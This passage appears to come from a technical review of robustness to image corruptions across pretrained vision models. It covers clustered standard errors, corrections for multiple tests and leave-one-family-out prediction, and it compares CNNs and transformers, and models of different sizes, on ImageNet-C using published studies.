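Take an invented collection of 40 families with 25 checkpoints each, in which half the families have a certain attribute. Families differ from one another with a standard deviation of 4 points, and checkpoints within a family with a standard deviation of 3. Treating all 1,000 checkpoints as independent gives the difference between the two halves a standard error of $5\sqrt{2/500}$, or 0.3 points. The correct value is

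$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{20}\left(4^2 + \frac{3^2}{25}\right)} \approx 1.3$$

In the naive analysis, a difference of one point would look highly significant, at more than three standard errors, when it is actually less than one standard error. Adding families helps, but adding more checkpoints per family hardly does, because the 16 in the formula doesn't shrink.

Clustered standard errors correct for this. They keep the coefficients of an ordinary regression but estimate their variance from whole families:

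$$\widehat{V} = (X^\top X)^{-1}\left(\sum_F X_F^\top e_F\, e_F^\top X_F\right)(X^\top X)^{-1}$$

Here $X$ holds the columns of the regression, and $X_F$ and $e_F$ are the rows and residuals of family $F$. Residuals that share a sign within a family add up before the squaring, which makes the variance larger. With fewer than about 40 families, the formula tends to give standard errors that are still too small. The families also need to be broad enough, so Swin and its successor SwinV2 probably belong in the same one.

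Biologists have the same difficulty when they compare species, which share ancestors. *Inter-species regression analysis* shows that ignoring shared ancestry can also hide real effects. In its example, the analysis that ignored ancestry lost so much precision that it risked missing a real effect on testis size. In a model zoo, the same risk applies to attributes that vary within families, such as patch size, because differences between families add noise that a family term would remove.

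### Clean accuracy, size and family in 20 models

In *Image-Scale Robustness and Visual Recognition Performance*, Kirupakaran (2026) tested 20 ImageNet-1k classifiers from seven families on progressively smaller images and used regressions to compare clean accuracy, parameter count and architecture as predictors of robustness. The outcome variable is the characteristic scale, the smallest relative image size at which a network keeps a fixed share of its clean accuracy, so lower is better. Shrinking an image is not one of the ImageNet-C corruptions, but the same analysis applies directly to corruption error.

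| Columns in the regression | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of parameter count | 0.373 |
| Clean accuracy | 0.792 |
| Clean accuracy and logarithm of parameter count | 0.793 |
| Clean accuracy and family | 0.859 |

Clean accuracy and characteristic scale have a correlation of −0.890, with a 95% interval from −0.961 to −0.776. The fitted line, $S_c = 1.639 - 1.282\,a_0$, predicts a characteristic scale of 0.66 for a network with 76% clean accuracy and 0.59 for one with 82%. Parameter count adds almost nothing once clean accuracy is in the equation (p = 0.80).

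The share of variance a variable explains depends on when it enters the regression. Parameter count explains 37% of the variance if it enters first and 0.1% if it enters after clean accuracy. Clean accuracy explains 79% if it enters first and 42% if it enters after parameter count. Reporting only one order can therefore make parameter count look important or irrelevant. Averaging over both orders gives 61% to clean accuracy and 19% to parameter count. With more variables, the average covers all possible orders. Averaging does not show whether clean accuracy is a confounder or a mediator.

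Adding family raised the $R^2$ from 0.792 to 0.859, but this gain wasn't significant in a partial F-test (F = 0.863, p = 0.550) or a permutation test (p = 0.562). Under the equation in the paper, the two $R^2$ values imply an F of about 0.95. The published 0.863 fits better if both models also contain parameter count, but the gain is far from significant either way.

That is weak evidence against an effect of architecture, because the test had little chance of detecting one. Family uses six coefficients and leaves 12 residual degrees of freedom. To reach p < 0.05, family would have had to raise the $R^2$ to about 0.92, explaining 60% of the variance that clean accuracy left unexplained. Two of the seven families, Swin and the vision transformer, have only one member each, so their coefficients just reproduce that member's score.

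Kirupakaran also looks at how far each network lies from the fitted line, but misinterprets the sign of the residuals. Swin-T has the largest positive residual (+0.057), which the paper describes as more tolerance to small images than its accuracy predicts. But a larger characteristic scale means that the network needs a larger image, so Swin-T is less tolerant than its accuracy predicts, and MobileNetV2, with a residual of −0.055, is more tolerant.

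### Many tests on one zoo

A study with ten attributes, 15 corruptions and two versions of the equation produces 300 coefficients. If no attribute had any effect, about 15 of the coefficients would still have p < 0.05.

Hesse and colleagues compare retained accuracy on ImageNet-C in 12 pairs of configurations, counting A1, A2 and A3 separately, and use an asterisk to mark differences with p < 0.2. If the 12 tests were independent and there were no real effects, we would expect 2.4 asterisks, with a 93% chance of at least one. They report seven asterisks, five of them with p < 0.05. That is too many to be luck alone, but a single asterisk means little, and three of the five results with p < 0.05 come from the A1, A2 and A3 scores, which conflict with other measurements.

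Holm's correction is a simple way to account for multiple tests. It sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, compares the smallest with $0.05/m$, the next with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that is not below its threshold. With 12 tests, the smallest p-value must be below about 0.004.

A permutation test can account for overlap among the tests. The researcher shuffles the attribute values among families, refits everything, records the largest test statistic, and repeats this a few thousand times. An attribute counts as significant only if its statistic in the unshuffled data exceeds the largest statistic in at least 95% of the shuffles. Shuffling among individual checkpoints would break up the families and bring back the false precision described above. *On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2020) used permutation for a related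 purpose. It regressed each of its robustness measures on ImageNet accuracy across 39 models and tested whether the residuals shared any components. Only one shared component was distinguishable from those found in randomly permuted values.

Corrections within a study can't account for different studies reusing the same scores. Many groups have looked for patterns in timm, and a hypothesis formed by browsing its scores will tend to hold up on those scores. Checkpoints released after the hypothesis was formed offer a fairer test.

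### Predicting families left out of the fit

The most informative check is to remove a family, fit the equation to the rest and predict the scores of the missing networks. Their own $u_F$ is unknown, so the prediction sets it to zero. Repeating this for every family gives one prediction $\hat y_i$ per checkpoint. For comparison, $\hat y_i^{\,0}$ comes from the same procedure without the attribute columns. The gain from knowing the design is then

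$$Q = 1 - \frac{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i)^2}{\sum_i (y_i - \hat y_i^{\,0})^2}$$

If $Q$ is zero or negative, the attributes do not help to predict the corruption error of an unfamiliar architecture, even if their coefficients are statistically significant. The procedure also identifies coefficients that depend on one family. In the chain from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16, removing any of the five networks makes it impossible to estimate the coefficient of at least one attribute.

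Leaving out random checkpoints is a much easier test than leaving out whole architectures. If four of the five ViT-B/16 checkpoints stay in the fit, the regression already has data on the fifth's architecture. *Interfaces and Modules* (2026), which predicts the losses of 1,200 small vision transformers, avoids this by keeping all 12 networks of each architecture on the same side of the split. *Hierarchical Graph Metanetworks* also tests on larger architectures. One of its test sets has 96 models from six unseen architectures similar in size to those in the training set, and another has 72 models from the nine largest architectures, all bigger than any in the training set.

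Kirupakaran's leave-one-family-out analysis drops each family in turn and recalculates the correlation among the remaining models. The correlation stays between −0.915 and −0.845, so no single family creates the trend. Despite its name, the analysis doesn't predict corruption error for the family that was left out.

Fridovich-Keil and colleagues show that a predictor can fail badly on a new group of models. They tested 66 ImageNet models: 28 standard networks, 5 from the RobustBench leaderboard, and 33 made by mixing the weights of CLIP vision transformers before and after fine-tuning. Their predictors describe how a trained network behaves. To measure two of them, jitter and distance, they split an image into waves and gradually replaced the strengths of the waves (the amplitudes) with those of another image. They left the positions of the waves unchanged, and people can still recognize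 the picture. Jitter, the label used here for their high-frequency fraction, is how erratically the network's predictions change during the replacement. Distance is how far the replacement can go before the predicted class changes.

The table gives the $R^2$ for accuracy on three ImageNet-C corruptions, with the CLIP models before the slash and the other 33 after it:

| Predictor | Contrast | Defocus blur | Gaussian noise |
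|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy | 0.60 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.81 | 0.68 / 0.65 |
| Jitter | 0.95 / 0.06 | 0.95 / 0.03 | 0.90 / 0.14 |
| Distance | 0.91 / 0.85 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.82 / 0.93 |

Jitter explains almost all of the variance among the CLIP models but almost none among the others. All 33 CLIP models derive from three architectures, so they are far from independent. Distance does well in both groups here, but it explains only 15% of the variance in the non-CLIP models' accuracy on the natural images of ImageNet-A. Fridovich-Keil and colleagues conclude that no metric, including clean accuracy, is consistently the best explanation of robustness, and they describe their evidence as correlational. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026) similarly notes that several assumptions about model biases, such as a preference for texture over shape, have not held up in large evaluations.

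Measuring these predictors requires a trained network, so they can't replace design attributes. They are still useful in a regression for checking how an attribute affects corruption error. If larger patches lower corruption error by making predictions less sensitive to amplitudes, adding distance to the regression should shrink the coefficient for patch size.

### What published studies do instead

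Most large comparisons of pretrained models don't fit an equation like the one above. Kim and colleagues compare pairs of model names, and Hesse and colleagues compare group means and compute rank correlations. *RobustART* (2021) aligns the training settings of 49 models from 15 families and plots robustness against size within each family. *LR0.FM* (2025) ranks 66 vision-language and similar foundation models on low-resolution images and sorts them by parameter count before comparing designs.

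The closest thing to a full regression uses NAS-Bench-201, a purpose-built collection of every network obtainable by choosing one of five operations for each of six connections in a small building block. This gives $5^6$ = 15,625 combinations, of which 6,466 are distinct. Because the collection covers every combination, the choice of operation at one connection is uncorrelated with the choices at the others. *An Evaluation of Zero-Cost Proxies* (Lukasik, Moeller and Keuper, 2023) used a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict the accuracy of these networks from 15 quantities that can be computed before training. Fitted on 80% of the networks and tested on the rest, the forest reached an $R^2$ on CIFAR-10 of 0.97 for clean accuracy and 0.65 for accuracy under PGD, a strong adversarial attack.

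Used alone, the most important feature scored 0.84 for clean accuracy but −0.31 for PGD, which is worse than predicting the average for every network. A ranking of features by importance therefore doesn't show how well the top feature predicts alone. Lukasik and colleagues also advise caution in comparing the importance of correlated features, which is even more important for a public model zoo. The dataset they used, *Neural Architecture Design and Robustness* (2023), also includes CIFAR-10-C scores for all 6,466 networks, so the same analysis is possible for common corruptions. But the networks share one overall layout and none uses attention, so they can't settle the questions about stems, hierarchy or token mixers that arise with timm models.

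| Study | Models | Method | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | 1,174 | Pairs, rank difference | Gaussian noise |
| Hesse and colleagues | 326 | Matched group means, rank correlation | ImageNet-C and eight other measures |
| *RobustART* | 49 | Aligned training, comparison by size | Several kinds of noise |
| *LR0.FM* | 66 | Rank correlation, groups by size | Low resolution |
| Fridovich-Keil and colleagues | 66 | Regression on one predictor at a time | Natural shifts and ImageNet-C |
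| Kirupakaran | 20 | Regression on accuracy, size and family | Image scale |
| Lukasik and colleagues | 6,466 | Random forest | Adversarial accuracy |

Six arXiv searches found no paper from 2025 or 2026 that fits one regression on all these attributes to hundreds of models scored on ImageNet-C, though they could have missed a paper published only elsewhere. The evidence on individual attributes therefore comes from matched pairs and group averages, which adjust for some of the terms in the equation but never all of them together.

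## Convolution, attention and other token mixers

Large comparisons of convolutional networks (CNNs) and transformers on ImageNet-C reach different conclusions. Hesse and colleagues find that transformers keep more of their accuracy than CNNs. *Robust ART* (Tang, Gong and colleagues, 2021) ranks CNNs first, transformers second and MLP-Mixers last. An MLP-Mixer passes information between image positions with small fully connected networks instead of convolution or attention. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) finds that the newest CNNs are about as robust as the best transformers.

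The studies held different things fixed, which explains much of the disagreement:

| Study | Networks | Size | Training data and recipe | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hesse and colleagues | 46 on each side | Paired within one million parameters | Equal numbers from each training setup, details not matched | Equal on average |
| Tang and colleagues | 49 | Compared at similar sizes | ImageNet-1k and one recipe for all, except optimizer and learning rate | Not matched |
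| Liu and colleagues | 55 | Reported, not matched | Grouped by type of training, recipes not matched | Not matched |

### Pairs of equal size

Hesse and colleagues left out CNNs from before 2020 because vision transformers only appeared that year. They paired CNNs and transformers whose parameter counts differed by less than a million, and balanced the number of each across setups such as adversarial training. Both groups average 40 million parameters.

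| | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CNNs | 0.81 | 0.62 |
| Transformers | 0.81 | 0.69 |

Multiplying the averages gives a corrupted accuracy of about 50% for the CNNs and 56% for the transformers. The difference in retained accuracy is significant at p < 0.05. According to the paper, this comparison controls fewer variables than its other comparisons and should be interpreted with caution.

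The paper gives the number of models as 46, which almost certainly means 46 pairs, because the same column gives 11 for adversarial training and the appendix lists 11 standard networks for that comparison. The 46 entries include repeats, since a network is listed again each time it is paired with another one. The CNNs come mostly from three families (RegNetY, EfficientNetV2 and ConvNeXt), while the transformers come from about fifteen.

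Repeats and shared families make the result less certain than the p-value suggests. If the CNN entries came in three groups of about 15, with an illustrative correlation of 0.5 between scores within a group, their effective sample size would be about six. The true correlation may differ, but a t-test that treats the 46 CNNs as independent greatly overstates the evidence.

The CNN average also includes RegNetY-4GF, whose retained accuracy of 0.02 is implausible. If the true value were about 0.56, in line with the rest of its family, each appearance of the erroneous value among the 46 entries would make the CNN average 0.012 too low. Correcting one appearance would shrink the gap from 0.07 to about 0.06, and correcting three would halve it.

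A different selection of networks gives a much smaller gap. Among the networks that Hesse and colleagues used to compare training datasets, the transformers lead by 0.02 with ImageNet-1k training and by 0.04 with ImageNet-21k. These groups are not paired by size, and the transformers average 85 million parameters against 69 million for the CNNs. Eight of the 14 CNNs are ConvNeXt or ConvNeXtV2 networks, so the choice of CNNs may largely explain why the gap is 0.02 rather than 0.07.

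The paper's scores for individual networks allow closer comparisons. Each pair below has similar size, the same type of training and almost the same clean accuracy:

| Training | Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Retained accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial, by Liu and colleagues | Swin-B | 87 | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| | ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 0.77 | 0.64 |
| Adversarial, by Singh and colleagues | ViT-B | 87 | 0.77 | 0.69 |
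| | ConvNeXt-B | 88 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Self-supervised with ImageNet-21k, then fine-tuned | EVA02-B/14 | 87 | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| | ConvNeXtV2-B | 88 | 0.87 | 0.79 |

The transformer leads in all three pairs, by 0.01, 0.05 and 0.02. In the first two pairs, one research group trained both networks, which removes many differences in training recipe. The self-supervised pair is less closely matched, because its two networks come from different groups and used different pretraining methods. The six networks may not be typical of their families, because the paper lists the self-supervised pair in the top five of its default overall ranking and the four adversarially trained networks in the top five of a version that uses a stronger adversarial attack. Even so, they suggest that a transformer's advantage over a modern CNN is nearer to 0.03 than to 0.07.

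The transformer label also covers many networks that contain convolutions. LeViT, CoaT, ConViT and FastViT, for example, combine the two operations or build convolution-like behaviour into attention. The comparison is therefore between two loosely defined groups of designs and cannot isolate the effect of replacing convolution with attention.

### One recipe for every architecture

Tang and colleagues trained 49 architectures from 15 families from scratch, which avoids the mixture of training recipes found in a model zoo. They trained every network for 100 epochs on ImageNet-1k with the same learning-rate schedule, label smoothing and light augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes). The CNNs used SGD, while the transformers and MLP-Mixers used AdamW with a smaller learning rate, because training these models with SGD can fail.

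With this recipe, the five best networks on ImageNet-C were all CNNs: ResNeXt-101, WideResNet-101, ResNet-152, ResNet-101 and RepVGG-B3. Three of them were also among the five most accurate on clean images.

The paper labels its ImageNet-C score as 1 − mCE, but the values look like plain average accuracy. Its ResNet-50 scores 41.4, which would mean an mCE of 58.6%, better than the 62.2% that Hendrycks and Dietterich measured for the much larger ResNeXt-101. As an accuracy, 41.4% is close to the 41.1% that Gavrikov and Keuper found for a ResNet-50 trained with the original recipe. The ratios below treat the scores as accuracies.

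| Network | Recipe | Clean accuracy (%) | ImageNet-C score | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Shared | 76.3 | 41.4 | 0.54 |
| ViT-B/16 | Shared | 66.7 | 30.0 | 0.45 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Shared | 62.6 | 26.6 | 0.43 |
| ViT-B/16 | Designed for transformers | 75.1 | 41.5 | 0.55 |
| ViT-B/16 | Shared, half adversarial | 70.0 | 42.3 | 0.61 |
| Mixer-B/16 | Shared, half adversarial | 68.3 | 38.4 | 0.56 |

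The first three rows reproduce the paper's order of CNN, transformer and MLP-Mixer, but clean accuracy falls in the same order, by almost 14 points. The recipe designed for transformers, which adds stronger augmentation such as Mixup and AutoAugment, raises ViT-B/16 by 8.5 points on clean images and 11.5 on ImageNet-C. Its score and ratio then match those of the ResNet-50 trained with the shared recipe.

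In "half adversarial" training, each batch contains clean images and adversarially altered copies of them. This training raised both clean and corrupted accuracy for ViT-B/16 and Mixer-B/16, but Tang and colleagues report that it lowered the clean accuracy of CNNs.

Whether the shared recipe leaves the transformer less robust than the CNN depends on how we adjust for clean accuracy. The transformer is less robust by the ratio, but more robust by effective robustness if the baseline is the logit line through 18 older CNNs in Taori and colleagues' data, with a slope of 1.38. ViT-B/16 is 0.476 logits below ResNet-50 on clean images and 0.500 below it on corrupted ones, so the adjusted difference is −0.500 + 1.38 × 0.476, or +0.16 logits in favour of the transformer. This is about three points of accuracy. The same calculation gives the MLP-Mixer an advantage of 0.24 logits over ResNet-50.

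The calculation shows that the deficit in this study is no larger than a difference of 10 to 14 points in clean accuracy would predict. It doesn't show that transformers or MLP-Mixers are more robust than CNNs, because their calculated advantages disappear if the slope is close to 1, and Taori and colleagues' average covers more corruptions than ImageNet-C does.

The study therefore does not directly contradict Hesse and colleagues, who compared networks with equal clean accuracy, most of them trained with recipes that suit their architecture. Tang and colleagues gave every architecture the same short, lightly augmented training, under which the transformers recognize fewer images of any kind.

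The two approaches reflect a disagreement about what makes a comparison fair. Tang and colleagues argue that earlier studies favoured transformers by training them with heavy augmentation that the CNNs did not get. Liu and colleagues object that training all models the same way produces weak networks that don't represent the state of the art. Both have a point, because a shared recipe can suit some architectures better than others. AugMix raised the ImageNet-C score of ResNet-50 from 41.4 to 44.3 and that of Mixer-B/16 from 26.6 to 40.3. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, raised ViT-B/16 from 29.9 to 40.5. Pretraining on ImageNet-21k also helped ViT-B/16 far more than ResNet-50.

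A study could resolve this by training each architecture with several recipes and comparing each architecture's best result, but this would require many more training runs.

### Old and new CNNs

Liu and colleagues collected most of their 55 networks from public sources and trained some. They also report 1 − mCE, and here the label is correct, because their ResNet-50 scores 23.3, which gives an mCE of 76.7%, the same as in the original benchmark. The table converts their scores to mCE, so lower is better. It pairs each transformer with a CNN that had the same type of training and has nearly the same clean accuracy.

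| Training | CNN | Clean (%) | mCE (%) | Transformer | Clean (%) | mCE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-1k | ResNet-50 | 75.9 | 76.7 | ViT-B | 75.8 | 65.7 |
| ImageNet-1k | DenseNet-121 | 74.7 | 73.4 | ViT-S | 74.4 | 68.0 |
| Adversarial | ResNet-101 | 70.4 | 79.4 | ViT-S | 70.2 | 72.2 |
| ImageNet-21k first | ConvNeXt-S | 84.6 | 43.7 | ViT-B | 84.6 | 42.5 |
| ImageNet-21k first | ConvNeXt-B | 85.8 | 40.4 | ViT-L | 85.8 | 34.7 |

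At equal clean accuracy, the vision transformer has the lower mCE in every pair, by 5 to 11 points against the older CNNs and by 1.2 and 5.7 points in the two ConvNeXt pairs. But the ViT-L in the last row has 290 million parameters, over three times as many as the ConvNeXt-B next to it.

Matching models by size instead reverses the result. ViT-B and ConvNeXt-B have almost the same number of parameters (83 and 84 million in this paper). With ImageNet-21k pretraining, ConvNeXt-B has an mCE of 40.4% and ViT-B 42.5%. With ImageNet-1k alone, the figures are 46.8% and 65.7%, but most of that gap probably comes from ViT-B's lower clean accuracy (75.8%, compared with 83.8% for ConvNeXt-B). Hesse and colleagues list a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet-1k with a clean accuracy of 81%, so it seems Liu and colleagues' checkpoint was trained with a weak recipe.

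Comparing networks matched by size is more useful for choosing one to run on a device with limited memory. Comparing networks matched by accuracy comes closer to measuring whether a design resists corruption better than its clean accuracy suggests, but it can pair a large or heavily pretrained network with a small one, which introduces the bias described in the discussion of adjusting for clean accuracy.

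Liu and colleagues conclude that CNNs can match or exceed the natural robustness of transformers, but they measure natural robustness as an average over ten test sets. Three of these are ordinary clean tests (the ImageNet validation set, the same images with corrected labels, and ImageNetV2), so the average gives heavy weight to clean accuracy. After ImageNet-21k pretraining, ConvNeXt-L and ViT-L both score 57.4% on this average, but on ImageNet-C alone ViT-L has a slightly lower mCE, 34.7% against 36.3%.

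The paper attributes ConvNeXt's success to its patch stem, larger kernels and smaller number of activation and normalization layers, and argues that self-attention is not essential. The claim about self-attention is better supported, because networks without it do reach the level of good transformers. The evidence for the other features is weaker because ConvNeXt and ResNet differ in all of them and in their training recipes, and the paper doesn't change the features one at a time.

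Other measurements suggest that the training recipe explains much of the difference in corruption error between ResNet and ConvNeXt. Liu and colleagues report an mCE of 70.4% for ResNet-101 and 49.5% for ConvNeXt-S, which is similar in size. Wang and colleagues report an mCE of 56.7% for a ResNet-101 with a clean accuracy of 81.9%, compared with 77.3% for Liu and colleagues' version. Its weights almost certainly come from a newer recipe. If so, better training accounts for about 14 of the 21 points between ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-S, leaving about seven for all the architectural changes together. ConvNeXt-S also has slightly higher clean accuracy than Wang and colleagues' ResNet-101.

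### CLIP backbones trained on the same images

OpenAI trained several versions of CLIP, some with ResNet image encoders and others with vision transformers. All of them used the same 400 million captioned images, the same objective and mostly the same recipe.

Hesse and colleagues found that CLIP's ResNet-50 retains 0.45 of its accuracy on ImageNet-C, while CLIP's base-size transformer retains 0.64. This gap of 0.19 is far larger than the general gap between CNNs and transformers. In the meta-analysis by Feuer, Joshi and Hegde, CLIP's ResNet-50 also performs far worse than CLIP's large transformer on artificial shifts.

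However, the gap may reflect network size rather than attention, even though the networks share training data. The ResNet-50 is smaller than either transformer, and size is strongly related to robustness among web-trained networks. CLIP's larger ResNets would be the best check, but Hesse and colleagues' score for the ResNet-101 is one of the implausibly low values in their data. CLIP's networks are worth scoring again because they are among the few ResNets and transformers that share a web-scale dataset.

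A newer CNN does much better on this kind of test. Hesse and colleagues compare vision-language models on five sets of images with a changed style, including drawings and silhouettes. A ConvNeXt-L trained on LAION-2B has an average accuracy of 0.81, compared with 0.80 for a ViT-L/14 trained on the same dataset. Because these sets test changes of style, the result may not carry over to corruptions such as noise or blur. It does show that transformers don't always have a large advantage over CNNs trained on the same web images.

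### Attention and the attributes that come with it

Swin helps separate the effect of attention from that of other attributes because it combines attention with local windows and a hierarchical design, as in a CNN. Tang and colleagues found that Swin networks behave more like CNNs than like plain vision transformers, doing better than the latter on corrupted images and worse under adversarial attack. They suggest that the local windows and the hierarchy are responsible, but they did not test this. The shared training recipe is short, uses light augmentation and suits plain transformers badly, so Swin may also do better on corrupted images because the recipe suits it better.

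The adversarially trained pairs above fit this pattern. Swin-B retains almost the same accuracy as ConvNeXt-B (0.65 and 0.64), while a plain ViT-B retains 0.05 more than its ConvNeXt-B partner. If this holds more widely, the advantage is specific to plain vision transformers rather than common to all networks with attention. They differ from Swin in having global attention, constant resolution and larger patches, and two pairs of networks are too few to tell which of these matters.

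Swin can also do very well with other training. Its successor, SwinV2-B, retains 0.81 after supervised training on ImageNet-21k, matching EVA02-B/14 and slightly beating ConvNeXtV2-B. Each of these three models has a different training recipe, so their order is weak evidence about the token mixer.

Attention layers often have a wide reach, meaning that they can combine many positions at once. If a layer averages $n$ positions with equal weights and the noise at each position is independent, the standard deviation of the noise falls by a factor of $\sqrt{n}$. This factor is 3 for a 3×3 convolution, 7 for a 7×7 convolution, and 14 for global attention over 196 patches. These are upper limits, and the real benefit may be much smaller, because real layers use unequal weights and averaging also removes detail that the network needs. The argument applies to any mixer with a wide reach, including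 convolutions with large kernels, and it predicts a benefit for noise but not for blur.

The available test of kernel size gives little support to the idea that larger kernels lower corruption error. Tang and colleagues trained three "supernets", large networks that contain many smaller ones with shared weights. Two were types of ResNet and the third was MobileNetV3. They sampled 50 smaller networks from each supernet, differing only in kernel size. Larger kernels improved robustness to adversarial attacks, but their effect on corrupted images was unclear. This doesn't settle the question for ConvNeXt, which has a different block design and a longer training recipe, but it is a reason not to treat larger kernels as an established cause of ConvNeXt's low corruption error.

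The comparisons suggest a large robustness gap between plain vision transformers and older CNNs trained with older recipes, and a small one between transformers and ConvNeXt. When models have similar size, training type and clean accuracy, transformers retain 0.01 to 0.05 more of their clean accuracy under corruption, or about one to four points of corrupted accuracy. This range comes from only three pairs of models, too few for a reliable estimate. The gap could also be due to constant resolution, patch size or small differences in training.

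A study that records only "CNN" or "transformer" would group different token mixers together. It is better to record both the mixer and its reach, for example as local convolution, large-kernel convolution, windowed attention or global attention, and to give hybrids such as LeViT and CoaT their own category. The comparison should also be repeated without CNNs from before 2020, because their training recipes are older.

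There is much less evidence about the remaining mixers. The MLP results come from two networks, Mixer-B/16 and Mixer-L/16, and the training recipe left the smaller one at 62.6% clean accuracy. It gained almost 14 points from AugMix, which suggests that training contributed a lot to its last place. None of the three studies includes networks that mix by pooling or with state-space layers, which carry a running summary along the sequence of patches, so they provide no basis for ranking those mixers against convolution or attention.

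## Depth, width and parameter count

The classifiers that Wang and colleagues scored have between 5.6 million and 936 million parameters. Larger networks usually make fewer errors on both corrupted and clean images. A study of design attributes therefore has to test whether size still predicts corruption error once clean accuracy is taken into account, and whether depth and width have different effects.

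### Two opposite claims about scale

*On Robustness and Transferability of Convolutional Neural Networks* concludes that "the effect of scale overshadows all other dimensions", but Wang and colleagues concluded that corruption robustness does not necessarily grow with model size or data size.

The Google researchers compared a ResNet-50 with a ResNet-101x3, which is deeper and three times as wide. They trained both on subsets of ImageNet-21k, from 1 million images up to the full 13 million, and then fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The larger network's error was 5–20% lower in relative terms across a group of test sets that included ImageNet-C. More data and longer training together cut its error by another 20–30%. The extra size sometimes increased error when training was long but used only part of the data. Similarly, Bhojanapalli and colleagues found that larger transformers needed more data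 to benefit from their size.

The claim about "all other dimensions" covers only the training schedule and the test resolution, which the researchers compared with scale, meaning both model size and data size. Every network in this experiment was a ResNet, so the results don't show whether size matters more than the token mixer.

The experiment can't separate the effects of depth and width either, because ResNet-101x3 is both deeper and wider than ResNet-50. Tripling the width of a convolutional network multiplies most of its weights by nine, because each layer has three times as many inputs and outputs. ResNet-101 has about 45 million parameters, so the x3 version has roughly 400 million, or 16 times as many as ResNet-50, with a factor of nine from width and the remaining 1.7 from depth.

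Wang and colleagues plotted mCE against parameter count for 35 pretrained networks. mCE fell roughly linearly up to about 100 million parameters. Beyond that, the gains were very small, and Wang and colleagues judged that they did not justify the extra computation.

### How far the measure explains the disagreement

Wang and colleagues publish enough data to convert their results to the Google researchers' measure. Each row below compares a smaller and a larger network from one family. The last column gives the average fall in ImageNet-C error per doubling of the parameter count.

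| Networks | Training data | Parameters (millions) | Fall in clean error (%) | Fall in ImageNet-C error (%) | Fall per doubling (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EdgeNeXt-S to B | ImageNet-1k | 5.6 to 18.5 | 15.0 | 13.0 | 7.8 |
| CoAtNet-nano to 1 | ImageNet-1k | 15.1 to 41.7 | 19.1 | 10.5 | 7.3 |
| MViTv2-B to L | ImageNet-1k | 51.5 to 218.0 | 5.5 | 5.7 | 2.8 |
| MaxViT-S to L | ImageNet-1k | 68.9 to 211.8 | 3.3 | 6.2 | 3.9 |
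| VOLO-D3 to D5 | ImageNet-1k | 86.3 to 295.5 | 5.7 | 9.0 | 5.2 |
| ConvNeXt-B to L | ImageNet-21k first | 88.6 to 197.8 | 5.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Swin-B to L | ImageNet-21k first | 87.8 to 196.5 | 7.3 | 6.6 | 5.7 |
| BEiTv2-B to L | ImageNet-21k first | 86.5 to 304.4 | 9.5 | 24.2 | 14.1 |

Parameter count doubles about four times from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101x3, so the Google researchers' 5–20% gain works out to 1.3–5.4% per doubling. The three large families trained on ImageNet-1k gained 2.8–5.2% per doubling. Wang and colleagues call these families' gains very small, but they are about the same size as the gains the Google researchers call substantial.

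Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the scale on which each group plotted its results. On a linear axis of parameter count, going from 100 to 200 million parameters takes up as much space as going from 1 to 101 million, so equal gains per doubling look like a curve that flattens out. Some of the flattening is real, since the two small families gained more per doubling than the large ones, but the small and large families also differ in design and training.

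Among the pretrained rows, the effect of size on corruption error varies too much to support a general rule. ConvNeXt-L is more accurate than ConvNeXt-B on clean images but no better on ImageNet-C, while a similar increase in size cut BEiTv2's ImageNet-C error by almost a quarter.

Clean accuracy also changes how to interpret Wang and colleagues' most striking example. They compared a 25.6-million-parameter ResNet-50 trained on a larger network's predictions (knowledge distillation) with a 936-million-parameter BiT-152 pretrained on ImageNet-21k. The small network had the lower mCE, 52.8% against 58.9%, but it was also more accurate on clean images, 82.8% against 78.3%. A line fitted to the logit-transformed clean and corrupted accuracies of the 24 networks that Wang and colleagues list with ImageNet-1k training (slope 1.39) predicts corrupted accuracies of 58.4% for the small network and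 48.3% for the large one. The small network actually scored 58.5%, almost exactly as predicted, while the large one scored 53.7%, about five points above its prediction.

That doesn't make BiT-152 the better choice for corrupted images. Its clean accuracy is low for such a large network, possibly because of the input resolution. The Google researchers found that BiT networks almost always do best at the resolution their developers recommend.

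### Size once clean accuracy is known

The same 24 networks allow a direct test. They come from ten families, from DenseNet to MaxViT, and range from 5.6 to 295 million parameters. The outcome in this regression is the logit of accuracy on ImageNet-C:

| Columns in the regression | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Logarithm of parameter count | 0.64 |
| Logit of clean accuracy | 0.87 |
| Both | 0.87 |

When the regression omits clean accuracy, each doubling of parameters is associated with a 0.16-logit increase in corrupted accuracy, or about four percentage points for a network near 50%. When clean accuracy is included, the increase falls to 0.01 logits (standard error 0.03), or a quarter of a point. Kirupakaran's regression on 20 networks and shrinking images gave the same pattern.

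The result has two weaknesses. The 95% interval for the adjusted effect runs from about −1.3 to +1.8 points per doubling, and the upper end would mean a gain of about seven points over four doublings. The standard error also treats networks from the same family as independent. Comparing the smallest and largest members of each family is no more conclusive, because the larger network does better relative to the line in five families and worse or the same in four.

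The Google researchers reported that scale improved robustness disproportionately, with only marginal gains on the ImageNet validation set. This pattern can arise without any special effect of size. From VOLO-D3 to D5, clean accuracy rises by 0.8 points and ImageNet-C accuracy by 3.4 points. The line predicts 2.2 points of the ImageNet-C gain, because a small gain near 85% clean accuracy corresponds to a larger one near 64% ImageNet-C accuracy. That leaves 1.2 points for size to explain.

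Another result in the Google paper also suggests that models differ little in robustness once clean accuracy is taken into account. The researchers trained simple classifiers to tell 12 groups of models apart, first from clean accuracy alone and then with other scores added. Most robustness scores helped very little, and scores on test sets derived from ImageNet images, such as ImageNet-C, helped less than scores on other datasets or on video.

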